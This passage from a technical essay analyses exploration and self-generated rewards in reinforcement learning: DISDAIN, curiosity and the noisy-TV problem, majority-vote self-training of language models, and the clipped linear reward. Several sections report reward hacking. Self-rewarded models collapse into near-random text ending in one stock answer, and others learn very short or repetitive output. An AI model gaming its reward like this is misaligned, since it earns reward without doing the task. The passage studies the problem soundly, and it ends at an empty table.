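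$$r_{\text{DISDAIN}} = H\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(\cdot \mid \tau)\Big] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big[q_i(\cdot \mid \tau)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Take two discriminators and two labels. If two labels really do share a square, both discriminators learn to answer 50/50. The entropy of their average is 1 bit, the average of their entropies is also 1 bit, and the bonus is 0. In an unfamiliar square, one discriminator might answer 90/10 and the other 10/90. Their average is again 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each has an entropy of only 0.47, so the bonus is 0.53 bits. As the agent returns and the discriminators learn, they come to agree and the bonus disappears.

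In Four Rooms, agents without a bonus never learned more than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, and the best runs reached about 90 of a possible 103. Training several discriminators without adding the bonus helped only a little. A simpler bonus for rarely visited squares worked about as well as DISDAIN here, but it requires counting visits, which is impractical in Atari games because there are so many possible screens. DISDAIN also increased the number of skills learned across 57 Atari games.

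Li and colleagues got almost the same result in Four Rooms with a single discriminator by switching to a reward function they call the clipped linear reward. They acknowledge that this deals with the noisy rewards but not directly with the uninformative data.

### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Curiosity rewards treat a model's ignorance in the opposite way. In Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a network $f$ predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and the reward is the squared prediction error,

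$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ converts an observation into a shorter list of numbers. Unfamiliar places now give a high reward, which falls as the network learns to predict them. With no other reward at all, one version of the agent scored higher than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games.

However, the prediction error falls only where there is something to learn. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world in which half of the squares show 200 pixels, each randomly set to black or white on every visit. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which always gives an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$. An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep collecting this reward forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent that keeps watching a television showing static.

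Burda and colleagues trained an agent to find the exit of a nine-room maze, with a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The agent never found the exit without curiosity, but with it usually learned to get there every time. They then added a TV to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some long runs still succeeded.

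### What normalising and clipping do to a curiosity reward

Prediction errors vary a lot between games and over the course of training, so engineers usually rescale them. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) divides the curiosity reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns. It clips the game's own rewards to between −1 and 1, but not the curiosity reward. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) also divides the prediction error $\ell$ by a running standard deviation $\sigma$. It then optionally subtracts the running mean $\mu$ of the divided errors and clips the result from below at zero, giving $\max(\ell/\sigma - \mu,\,0)$, which removes the smaller rewards and keeps the largest ones.

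Suppose the prediction error in a new room starts at 8 and falls to 1 as the network learns, while the error in front of a random TV is always 7. For simplicity, let $\sigma$ and $\mu$ both stay at 2.

| Treatment of the error | New room, at first | New room, later | Random TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Divide by 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Cap at 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Divide by 2, subtract 2, replace negatives with 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

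The TV ends up as the more rewarding place to be under every treatment. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation doesn't change their order, and if the standard deviation shrinks during training, the TV's reward grows. A cap limits the TV's reward at each step but not how many steps the agent can keep collecting it. The clip in BYOL-Explore is meant to focus the agent on the least predictable parts of the world first and let it move on once they become predictable, but a random source never becomes predictable.

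None of these operations can distinguish novelty from noise, because each uses only the size of the error. If a room the agent has never seen and a TV it has watched a million times both have an error of 7, any function of that number gives them the same reward. Telling them apart requires more information, such as disagreement between several networks or a record of how the error has changed.

In random network distillation, the method in the second of the two Burda papers, a fixed network with random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list from the same screen. The list depends only on the current screen, not on chance, so the prediction error is high mainly for unfamiliar screens.

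Burda and colleagues compared this bonus with one based on predicting the next screen, keeping the normalisation and everything else the same. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, plain PPO with no bonus 2,497, and next-screen prediction 400. The game emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next step would take it into the next one. The next-screen agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms to collect the bonus this uncertainty produced. This is the noisy-TV problem, and normalisation did not prevent it.

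*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that an agent trained with random network distillation would soon get little bonus from watching a TV with a few fixed pictures, but could get stuck forever watching one with an endless supply of new pictures. The bonus also failed to help skill discovery on Atari, where Strouse and colleagues found that its best weight was about zero. They suggest that it suits tasks with a fixed reward, whereas the skill reward keeps changing.

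Other remedies also change what the reward measures. One is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, an idea that *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. A TV that never becomes more predictable then produces no reward. Measuring the fall in error has taken a lot of computation for large networks, and *Curiosity-Critic* is a recent attempt to make it practical. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) gives the network a summary of the unpredictable part of the outcome after the event, and rewards only the error that remains.

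### Language models that reward themselves

A language model can also produce its own rewards, which makes the policy and the source of the reward the same network. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) distinguishes rewards for the model's confidence in what it writes from rewards for agreement among its answers. The best-known agreement reward is the majority vote. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer serves as the label, and each response gets 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

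Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model by rewarding answers that matched the majority of 32 answers to the same question. At its peak, accuracy on competition problems outside the training set was about double the starting level. On two of three training sets, peak accuracy matched that of training with the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The model ended up writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. Giving the same answer every time makes the vote unanimous, so the model earns the maximum reward on every question.

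He et al. found the same rise and fall with five self-generated rewards on a smaller model. Changing the training settings mostly affected when the decline came. Even with the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Their explanation starts with a single question. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the most common answer, and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. If training fully optimised the majority-vote reward, the new probability would be

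$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.4$, this gives 0.64. If each round starts from the result of the last, the next values are 0.83 and 0.93, and the probability approaches 1. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a similar result. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, and the proof by He and colleagues assumes that the most common answer never changes.

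Majority-vote training sometimes turns a wrong majority into a right one, which this account rules out. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied 66 hard test problems on which a model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. All problems share the same network parameters, so each question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The errors from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled, while the correct votes pushed in a common direction.

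Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct labels in two ways and measured the cosine between the resulting expected update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule, so that the longest correct responses lost their reward and the shortest wrong ones gained it, reduced the cosine to 0.29. Flipping 31% by the same rule brought it to −0.13, so training would have made the model worse. Majority voting got 7.5% of rewards wrong, and its cosine was about 1.

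These measurements explain the early gains better than the later collapse. In 20 steps of actual training, majority-vote rewards raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points and correct labels raised it by 26.2, a gap of 2.5 points. The gap was 7.3 points when the model took a vote over 64 answers, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct labels. The errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. If the model learned to give one stock answer to every question, all questions would share that error, so it would not cancel at all.

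### What the bound did for self-rewarded models

Majority-vote rewards are always 0 or 1, so the collapse happened under a strict bound. The five rewards that He and colleagues compared have different ranges, and the way each one failed had little to do with its range:

| Reward | Possible values | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 or 1 | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty (how far the next-word probabilities are from uniform) | 0 upwards, no limit | Slow decline |
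| Probability of the whole response | 0 to 1 | Very short answers |
| Low entropy of the next-word probabilities | Finite range, maximum 0 | Repetitive text |
| Average log probability of the words written | No lower limit, maximum 0 | Repetitive text |

Self-certainty has no upper limit, yet it was among the slowest rewards to fail. The probability of the whole response is always between 0 and 1, but it is calculated by multiplying one probability per word, so shorter answers score higher and the model learned to write them. Repeating a predictable phrase raises the average log probability whether or not the scale has a lower limit.

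A bound prevents one extremely large reward from dominating an update, but that was not the problem here. With majority voting, a bounded reward also stops contributing to the update once all the answers to a question agree, because every advantage is then zero. This limits further damage on that question, but the reward then provides no signal to help a collapsed model recover.

The amount of training data mattered more. He et al. trained for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO, and the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In another run, they chose 32 problems on which almost all the majority votes were wrong, and the model still improved on other tests. They suggest that the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour much. After training on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the figure for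 512.

Whether a model can learn from its own rewards also depends on its earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models could learn maths and science from self-generated rewards, while Llama models could not. A Llama model succeeded after further pretraining on maths and fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning.

Another option is to keep the majority vote but change which answers it uses. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewords each question and compares answers across the two versions. Its voting accuracy stayed stable on three models where the accuracy of plain majority voting declined sharply. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when performance peaks, but finding the peak requires a small set of problems with known answers.

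## The clipped linear reward and its effect on noise

The skill-discovery reward is the logarithm of the probability the discriminator assigns to the right label, minus a constant. The logarithm is steep near zero, so a small error in a low probability becomes a large error in the reward. Li and colleagues studied other functions in place of the logarithm and chose the probability itself.

### From an error in the probability to an error in the reward

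Let $q$ be the discriminator's probability for the right label after it has seen the trajectory, and $p$ the probability an error-free discriminator would give. Let $p_0$ be the prior, which is the label's probability before anyone sees the trajectory. With $N$ equally likely labels, $p_0 = 1/N$. The general reward is

$$r = g(q) - g(p_0),$$

where $g$ is an increasing function. Choosing $g = \log$ gives the usual reward, and $g(x) = x$ gives the linear reward $q - p_0$.

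If the discriminator's error is $d = q - p$, the reward noise is $g(p+d) - g(p)$, because the prior term cancels. A second-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve near $p$ with a parabola:

$$g(p+d) - g(p) \approx g'(p)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(p)\,d^2.$$

Now assume that $d$ has a mean of zero, a variance of $s^2$ and a symmetric distribution. The symmetry makes $\mathbb{E}[d^3]$ zero, which removes a cross term from the variance. The noise then has

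$$\text{bias} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(p)\,s^2, \qquad \text{variance} \approx g'(p)^2 s^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\,g''(p)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d^2).$$

For the natural logarithm, $g'(p) = 1/p$ and $g''(p) = -1/p^2$, so

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{s^2}{2p^2}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{s^2}{p^2} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d^2)}{4p^4}.$$

For the linear reward, $g' = 1$ and $g'' = 0$, so the bias is 0 and the variance is $s^2$. Both values are exact because a straight line has no higher-order terms.

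The log reward is therefore too low on average even if the discriminator errs equally often in both directions. If $p$ is 0.02, an error of +0.01 raises the log reward by 0.58 bits, but an error of −0.01 lowers it by 1 bit.

### Whether the errors really average zero

Li and colleagues checked the assumptions with violin plots, whose width at each height shows how common an error of that size is. The errors were roughly symmetric around zero except at the start of training.

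That exception matters because the discriminator is least reliable at the start. For example, when label 37 first takes the agent into a new room, an untrained discriminator's error is about −0.99, and the linear and log rewards are both 0. Changing $g$ does not reduce pessimistic exploration in a case like this.

Models that reward themselves may violate the assumptions for longer. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that these models' reward errors depend on the policy's confidence, change during training and can be biased towards over- or under-rewarding. The bias of a linear reward is then the mean of $d$, which need not be zero.

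### Comparing the noise on a common scale

The raw variances of the two rewards are in different units, so a fairer comparison divides the noise by the range between the reward for guessing at chance and the reward for being certain of the right label. With 128 labels, this range is $\ln 128 \approx 4.85$ nats (7 bits) for the log reward and 0.992 for the linear one.

Suppose $p = 0.02$ and $s = 0.01$. To first order, the standard deviation of the log reward is $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$, or about 10% of its range. (The second-order term brings it to 11%.) The linear reward has a standard deviation of 0.01, or 1% of its range. The first-order figures change with $p$ as follows:

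| Exact probability $p$ | Noise in the log reward | Noise in the linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Above a probability of about 0.2, the log reward is the less noisy of the two. The table uses the same error size at every probability, which is a simplification.

The linear reward shrinks the signal along with the noise. If the policy finds a trajectory that raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.021, the log reward rises by about 0.05 and the linear reward by 0.001. Each gain is a tenth of the corresponding noise. Any smooth $g$ multiplies small gains and small errors by the same factor, $g'(p)$, so the local signal-to-noise ratio can't explain the difference between the two rewards. If every trajectory in a batch had a probability near 0.02, using the linear reward would be much like taking smaller steps, and GRPO's normalisation would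 largely undo that reduction in step size.

The log and linear rewards differ in noise when probabilities vary. Suppose $p$ is 0.02 for half of a batch and 0.9 for the other half. With the log reward, the noise variance is about 2,000 times as large in the first half as in the second, so nearly all the noise in the update comes from the trajectories on which the discriminator is least confident. With the linear reward, both halves are equally noisy. Most probabilities are low early in training, so the log reward is also noisiest then.

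The parabola also understates the worst errors. If $q$ falls to 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.02, the approximation predicts that the log reward drops by 2.1 bits, but it actually drops by 7.6 bits, more than the range from chance to certainty. The linear reward drops by 2% of its range.

### Clipping at the prior

The clipped linear reward replaces negative values with zero:

$$r = \max(q - p_0,\, 0).$$

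Li and colleagues reason that giving the discriminator the trajectory should not lower the probability it assigns to the right label, so a $q$ below $p_0$ is presumably an error by the discriminator.

This is true on average but not for every trajectory. Suppose there are two labels, and the policy turns left 90% of the time under label A and 10% of the time under label B. When it turns right under A, even an error-free discriminator gives A a probability of only 0.1. The unclipped reward of −0.4 is correct and discourages turning right under A, but clipping changes it to 0. Turning left still earns 0.4, so the policy can still learn which way to go, but the difference in reward between the two turns falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

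Strouse and colleagues had already found it helpful to clip negative log rewards to zero. They first argued that this gives a tighter lower bound on the mutual information, but they withdrew the argument and now call the clip a heuristic. The argument holds for the average reward but not for individual rewards. For example, suppose a trajectory contains no information about which of two labels produced it, but the discriminator gives A a probability of 15/16 and B 1/16. The log rewards are 0.91 bits when the label is A and −3 bits when it is B, and their average is −1.05 bits. The mutual information is 0, so clipping the average would give the right answer. Clipping each reward before averaging gives 0.45 bits, which is too high.

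The clip matters much more for the log reward than for the linear one:

| Reward | Lowest value, 2 labels | Lowest value, 128 labels | Highest value, 128 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | no limit | no limit | 7 bits |
| Clipped log | 0 | 0 | 7 bits |
| Linear | −0.5 | −0.008 | 0.992 |
| Clipped linear | 0 | 0 | 0.992 |

The linear reward is bounded even without a clip. With 128 labels the clip removes at most 0.008, so nearly all the protection against extreme values comes from dropping the logarithm.

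### The bias that the clip adds

If a trajectory carries no information about the label, the correct reward is 0 and the unclipped linear reward is just the error $d$, which averages zero. The clip keeps the positive errors and discards the negative ones. The same operation is common inside neural networks, and Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Normalization Propagation*, give its mean and variance for a standard Gaussian input. For an error with standard deviation $s$, they become

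$$\text{mean} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,s, \qquad \text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\Big)s^2 \approx 0.34\,s^2.$$

Clipping reduces the variance by about two thirds, but a worthless trajectory now receives an average reward of $0.40\,s$. The mean squared error, which includes both this bias and the variance, is half what it was without the clip.

The bias fades as trajectories become more informative. If the correct reward is $\mu = p - p_0$, the average clipped reward is

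$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/s) + s\,\varphi(\mu/s),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) derives this formula. The bias is $0.08\,s$ when $\mu = s$ and less than $0.01\,s$ when $\mu = 2s$.

The bonus grows with the discriminator's error, so the baseline doesn't cancel it as it would a bonus that was the same for every trajectory. Suppose there are ten labels, and $s$ is 0.05 in a new area and 0.01 in a familiar one. If trajectories in both areas are uninformative, they get an average reward of 0.020 in the new area and 0.004 in the familiar one, so the policy drifts towards the new area.

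This effect resembles the exploration bonus in DISDAIN, but it is probably too small in Four Rooms to explain the clipped linear reward's similar result there. If the errors on an uninformative trajectory average zero, the clip can add at most $p_0$, which is 0.008 with 128 labels, while a familiar square that two labels share earns about 0.49.

### The chi-squared divergence

Replacing the logarithm also changes what the policy maximises. With an error-free discriminator and $N$ equally likely labels, the average linear reward over the labels that could have led to a trajectory $\tau$ is

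$$\sum_y p(y \mid \tau)\Big[p(y \mid \tau) - \frac{1}{N}\Big] = \sum_y p(y \mid \tau)^2 - \frac{1}{N} = \frac{1}{N}\,\chi^2,$$

where

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\big(p(y \mid \tau) - p(y)\big)^2}{p(y)}$$

is the chi-squared divergence between the label probabilities after and before seeing the trajectory. The log reward gives the KL divergence between the same two distributions.

Both measures are f-divergences. Li and colleagues connect their reward to *When Optimizing f-divergence is Robust with Label Noise* (Wei and Liu, 2020), which shows that a classifier trained to maximise certain f-divergences tolerates wrong labels. The connection is only suggestive, because the errors here are in the discriminator's estimates, not in the labels.

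The result also requires equally likely labels. The chi-squared divergence divides each squared difference by the label's prior, and the factor $1/N$ can be taken out of the sum only if all the priors are equal. With unequal priors, the average linear reward over all trajectories equals the average sum of squared differences without this division, so rare labels count for less. A reward of $q/p(y) - 1$ would restore the chi-squared divergence, but it would also divide the discriminator's errors by $p(y)$, making the rewards for rare labels very noisy.

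The two divergences can disagree about which policy is better. Suppose 128 skill labels each lead reliably to one square, and consider two policies:

- Under the first, the labels share squares in pairs, so they cover 64 squares. The average log reward is 6 bits and the average linear reward is 0.49.
- Under the second, 77 labels have a square of their own and the other 51 all end on the same one. The average log reward is 4.7 bits and the average linear reward is 0.60.

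The log reward is higher for the first policy, and the linear reward is higher for the second. When each label leads to a single square, the linear reward equals the number of occupied squares, which is 78 for the second policy. Both rewards are highest when every label has its own square, so the best policy is the same under both if the agent can reach it.

With an imperfect discriminator, the linear reward is no longer a lower bound on the quantity it estimates, because overconfidence can make it too high. Suppose two labels have exact probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 after a trajectory. The correct average linear reward is 0.02. If the discriminator gives the more likely label a probability of 1, the average rises to 0.10, whereas the average log reward falls without limit. Training limits this overestimate because the discriminator still learns from a logarithmic loss, which penalises confident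 mistakes.

### The trade-off between noise and information

A flatter function would reduce noise at low probabilities even further, though that isn't all that matters. Li and colleagues' sixth power, $g(x) = x^6$, has a slope of $6x^5$, or about 0.00000002 at a probability of 0.02. The next table compares it with the other two functions, again with 128 labels and $s = 0.01$. Values are percentages of each reward's range.

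| | Log | Linear | Sixth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at $p = 0.02$ | 10% | 1% | almost 0 |
| Gain when $p$ rises from 0.02 to 0.04 | 14% | 2% | almost 0 |
| Noise at $p = 0.9$ | 0.2% | 1% | 3.5% |
| Gain when $p$ rises from 0.45 to 0.9 | 14% | 45% | 52% |

At low probabilities, the sixth power shrinks both the gains and the discriminator's noise, but updates also have other sources of randomness. The policy samples its actions, and other trajectories in the batch receive much larger rewards, so a gain of almost 0 has no practical effect even if its noise is just as small. The derivation doesn't show that the linear function is the best compromise. The best compromise depends on how unreliable the low probabilities are and how much the policy still has to learn from them.

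Researchers training language models have run into both sides of this trade-off. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with nearly the same form as the clipped linear one. After a model writes out its reasoning, the method computes the average probability the model gives to the tokens (words or parts of words) of a known correct answer. It then subtracts the average the model gives without the reasoning, and clips the difference to between 0 and 1.

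Yu and colleagues average the token probabilities because multiplying them makes the reward too sensitive to a single token. If the probabilities change from 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, the product grows fivefold, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. On the Minerva maths problems, their method scored 56.5%, compared with 34.2% using a likelihood based on the product and 54.1% without the subtraction and clip. The last comparison removes both steps at once, but if a GRPO-style baseline compares answers to the same question, the subtraction alone cancels out, so the difference would have to come from the clip.

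Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found the opposite problem on long answers. They rewarded models with either the probability of the whole reference answer or its logarithm. A Llama model initially gave the tokens of mathematical proofs an average log probability of about −1.29, so a 100-token proof would have a probability of around $10^{-56}$. Raising the average to −1.11 would increase the log reward by about 18, but the probability would still be only about $10^{-48}$. The training algorithm didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the probability rewards stayed tiny.

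With the probability reward, the model's perplexity on the proofs stayed at 3.62 (lower perplexity means the reference answers are more likely). It fell to 3.04 with the log reward and to 3.05 with the average token probability, which is bounded but doesn't vanish for long answers. So the probability reward failed because it was flat at the probabilities the model gave the reference answers, and a bounded reward could avoid this problem.

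On short maths answers, where probabilities are much larger, the plain probability reward did at least as well as the log reward. When the same Llama model always chose the most likely next token, it solved 44.2% of test problems with the probability reward and 43.3% with the log reward. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it solved 41.4% and 34.7%, respectively. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the log reward leads models to spread probability over all plausible answers because it penalises confident mistakes so heavily.

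On the proofs, the log reward also shortened the model's reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, and the model's results only matched those of ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log probability for the correct answer, which probably started the shortening. The correlation did not appear in the plain probabilities, which compress the differences among small values too much.

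## Experiments with clean and noisy versions of the same reward

The derivation predicts that a discriminator's mistakes should do less damage under the linear reward than under the logarithm, at least while most probabilities are low. Li and colleagues tested this by training the same policy twice, once with a discriminator that was still learning and once with one that had finished learning.

### Reading digits through a small window

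They used the cluttered-image task, in which each picture contains one handwritten digit among distracting fragments. A recurrent attention model (RAM), a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, sees a small patch of the picture at a time. It takes 18 exploration steps, and the policy chooses where to look at each one. The discriminator then gives each of the ten digits a probability, and the reward depends on the probability $q$ of the right digit. The researchers compared three rewards:

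- **Accuracy-based:** 1 if the right digit has the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.
- **Clipped logarithmic:** $\max(\log q - \log 0.1,\ 0)$.
- **Clipped linear:** $\max(q - 0.1,\ 0)$.

The clean-reward runs trained a new policy with a frozen discriminator taken from a model that had already converged. In these runs, the accuracy-based, logarithmic and clipped linear rewards worked about equally well. In the noisy-reward runs, the discriminator learned together with the policy. The accuracy-based and logarithmic runs then did clearly worse than their clean versions, while the clipped linear run stayed close to its own.

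All three rewards have a finite range, so a bound alone can't explain this result. The accuracy-based reward stays between 0 and 1, but it turns small errors into large ones. Suppose the right answer is 3, the only other plausible digit is 8, and an error-free discriminator would give 3 a probability of 0.52. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 would give 8 the higher probability about a third of the time, and the reward would drop from 1 to 0. The same errors typically change the linear reward by only 0.05, or 6% of its range.

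Clipping the logarithm at zero removes its worst errors but leaves it steep just above the prior. A small error in $q$ there causes an error in the log reward up to $(N-1)/\ln N$ times as large as in the linear reward, with each error measured as a share of that reward's range. This ratio is about 4 with ten digits and 26 with 128 skill labels. If noise is what matters, the linear reward should therefore help more in skill discovery than on digits.

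Li and colleagues also tried other increasing functions of the probability. The plain linear function led to the best learning, ahead of both the logarithm and the sixth power.

### What the equal clean runs imply

The linear reward did better than the other two in the noisy runs, but all three did about equally well with the finished discriminator. If its advantage came from describing a better goal, it should have persisted there. The advantage seems to come from something that the finished discriminator removes, and reward noise is the obvious candidate. Because the clean runs were about equal, the linear reward's smaller training gap also reflects a real improvement in the noisy run.

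The argument has a weak point, though. A finished discriminator is probably very sure of itself most of the time, and the three rewards hardly differ when it is. The table gives each reward as a percentage of its maximum:

| Probability of the right digit | Accuracy-based | Clipped log | Clipped linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 or 100 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 78 | 56 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

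If nearly all the probabilities in the clean runs were below 0.1 or close to 1, the policy got almost the same rewards whichever function the researchers used. The clean runs would then barely test the middle of the range, where a half-trained discriminator's probabilities often fall. A difference in how the functions reward partial evidence could therefore appear only in the noisy runs and be mistaken for an effect of noise. A histogram of the finished discriminator's probabilities early in the clean runs would show how serious this problem is.

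Each result is also an average over only three random seeds. For two such averages to differ significantly at the usual 95% level, the gap between them has to be about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs. Large differences between learning curves can meet that threshold, but differences of a point or two in final accuracy may not.

### What else changes with a finished discriminator

Replacing the learning discriminator with a frozen one removes drift in the reward as well as random errors. A learning discriminator can give the same sequence of glimpses a different reward from one week of training to the next, so the policy has to keep adapting to a changing reward, whereas a frozen one always gives that sequence the same reward. The training gap therefore includes the effects of both this drift and the errors at any one moment.

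The finished discriminator was also trained on the output of a mature policy that usually found the digit. A new policy mostly looks at clutter, which the discriminator rarely saw in training, so its rewards may be least reliable when the new policy most needs them. Policies in the clean runs still learned well, but those runs don't show what would happen with an error-free reward.

For digits, the swap is still reasonable. The policy chooses where to look without access to the digit's label. Once we know which patches it saw and where they were, how it chose them adds no information about the digit. An error-free discriminator would therefore produce the same output for the same glimpses under any policy.

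Swapping in a finished discriminator from another run wouldn't produce a clean version of the skill discovery task, because the right answer depends on the policy being trained. The probability that label 37 led to a particular square depends on where the current policy goes under each of the 128 labels. A finished discriminator would already associate each label with a square, so training on its rewards would turn skill discovery into a navigation task with fixed destinations. The researchers measured the training gap only on digit recognition, so the noise explanation is an extrapolation for their other tasks.

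### Stopping early, counting objects and learning skills

The other experiments compare rewards that all come from a learning discriminator. One uses DT-RAM, a variant of the digit reader that can stop before using all 18 steps, so the policy has to learn from the reward when to stop as well as where to look.

In robotic object counting, the agent is given the name of an object, such as "cube_small_blue", and must count the matching objects on a table where objects block one another from view. On both tasks, agents trained with the clipped linear reward learned faster and performed better than those trained with the accuracy-based or clipped logarithmic rewards.

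The skill-discovery experiment uses the Four Rooms grid with 128 labels and adds DISDAIN, the bonus for disagreement between discriminators, to the comparison. The clipped linear reward did at least as well as DISDAIN, and it needs only one discriminator and no bonus weight. Strouse and colleagues had to tune that weight, settling on 10 in Four Rooms and 180 on Atari, and trained a separate value function for the bonus, which slowed learning and made it more variable.

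*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) describes another limitation of DISDAIN. The bonus at a square disappears as the discriminators learn about that square. If a few skills get there first and use up the bonus, the remaining skills get no extra reward for leaving the squares they already visit. The clipped linear reward has no bonus that can run out, but it also isn't designed to send the agent to new squares.

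Results from the two papers are hard to compare. Strouse and colleagues plot the best 10 of 20 seeds for each method in Four Rooms, which makes every method look more reliable than it is. The comparison with DISDAIN also covers only the grid world. On Atari, DISDAIN increased the number of skills in 52 of 57 games, by more than five in 18 of them, but the clipped linear reward has no comparable Atari result.

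### Taking the clip away

Li and colleagues also trained without clipping negative rewards. In skill discovery, clipping added about 23 skills with the linear reward but only about 1.5 with the logarithmic reward. On digits, it raised accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points. In object counting, it made no difference with the linear reward and lowered the score by 3.5 points with the logarithmic reward.

The 23 skills are surprising because, with 128 labels, the clip can only change a linear reward by less than 1% of the range. On digits it can change a reward by up to 0.1, yet the benefit was much smaller. So the clip didn't help the linear reward in Four Rooms by removing extreme values.

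One possible explanation is that the sign of a reward can matter more than its size. Strouse and colleagues use a table of action values in Four Rooms, and agents of this kind mostly pick the action with the highest value. Suppose the agent has ended on a square a few times under label 12. The discriminator then gives each of the other 127 labels a probability slightly below 1/128 there, so the agent gets a slightly negative reward for ending on that square under any of them. If untried actions have a value of 0, even a reward of −0.001 is enough to make the agent prefer them. With clipping, the reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to avoid the square. This could help it spread beyond the first room, but the penalty could also help it end on different squares under different labels, so the explanation remains a guess.

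The loss in object counting is easier to understand. The policy learns from negative rewards which views misled the discriminator, and the logarithmic reward carries a lot of information in its negative values. In the earlier example of turning left or right, where the correct label has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, clipping halves the difference between the two linear rewards. The unclipped log rewards are 0.85 and −2.32 bits, and clipping cuts their difference by 73%, from 3.17 to 0.85. This might be why clipping hurt the logarithmic reward but not the linear one, although with three seeds a difference of 3.5 points could also be partly luck.

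### Lower variance or less pessimism

Another possible explanation for the linear reward's success in Four Rooms is that it weakens pessimistic exploration, even if it doesn't help with random errors.

The table adds the linear reward to the earlier example, in which label 37 can share a familiar square with one other label or have a new square to itself.

| | Shared square | New square, at first | New square, later |
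|---|---|---|---|
| Log reward, in bits | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Linear reward | 0.492 | 0 | 0.992 |

Under the log reward, each early visit to the new square loses 6 bits and each later visit gains only 1 bit over staying put, so it takes six later visits to make up for one early one. Under the linear reward, one later visit is enough. The learner doesn't plan ahead like this, but the sizes of these losses and gains affect how strongly training pushes it back to the familiar square. The early loss is 86% of the log reward's range and 50% of the linear reward's. The calculation includes no random errors, and clipping negative rewards doesn't change it.

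The results from Strouse and colleagues also suggest that pessimism was the main problem in Four Rooms. Clipping negative log rewards to zero didn't get their agents out of the first room. Averaging several discriminators should reduce variance, but it helped far less than a bonus for rarely visited squares, which doesn't make the discriminator's output less noisy.

This still does not rule out the variance explanation. The Four Rooms ensemble had only two discriminators, so averaging could at best halve the variance, and both trained on the same batches, so they probably shared many errors. On Atari, a 40-member ensemble increased the number of skills in 35 of 57 games, compared with 52 for DISDAIN, but its discriminators also shared their training batches and most of their network.

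### Runs that could separate the explanations

Four further experiments would help, each run with both the clipped log and the clipped linear reward:

| Task | Change to the training run | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
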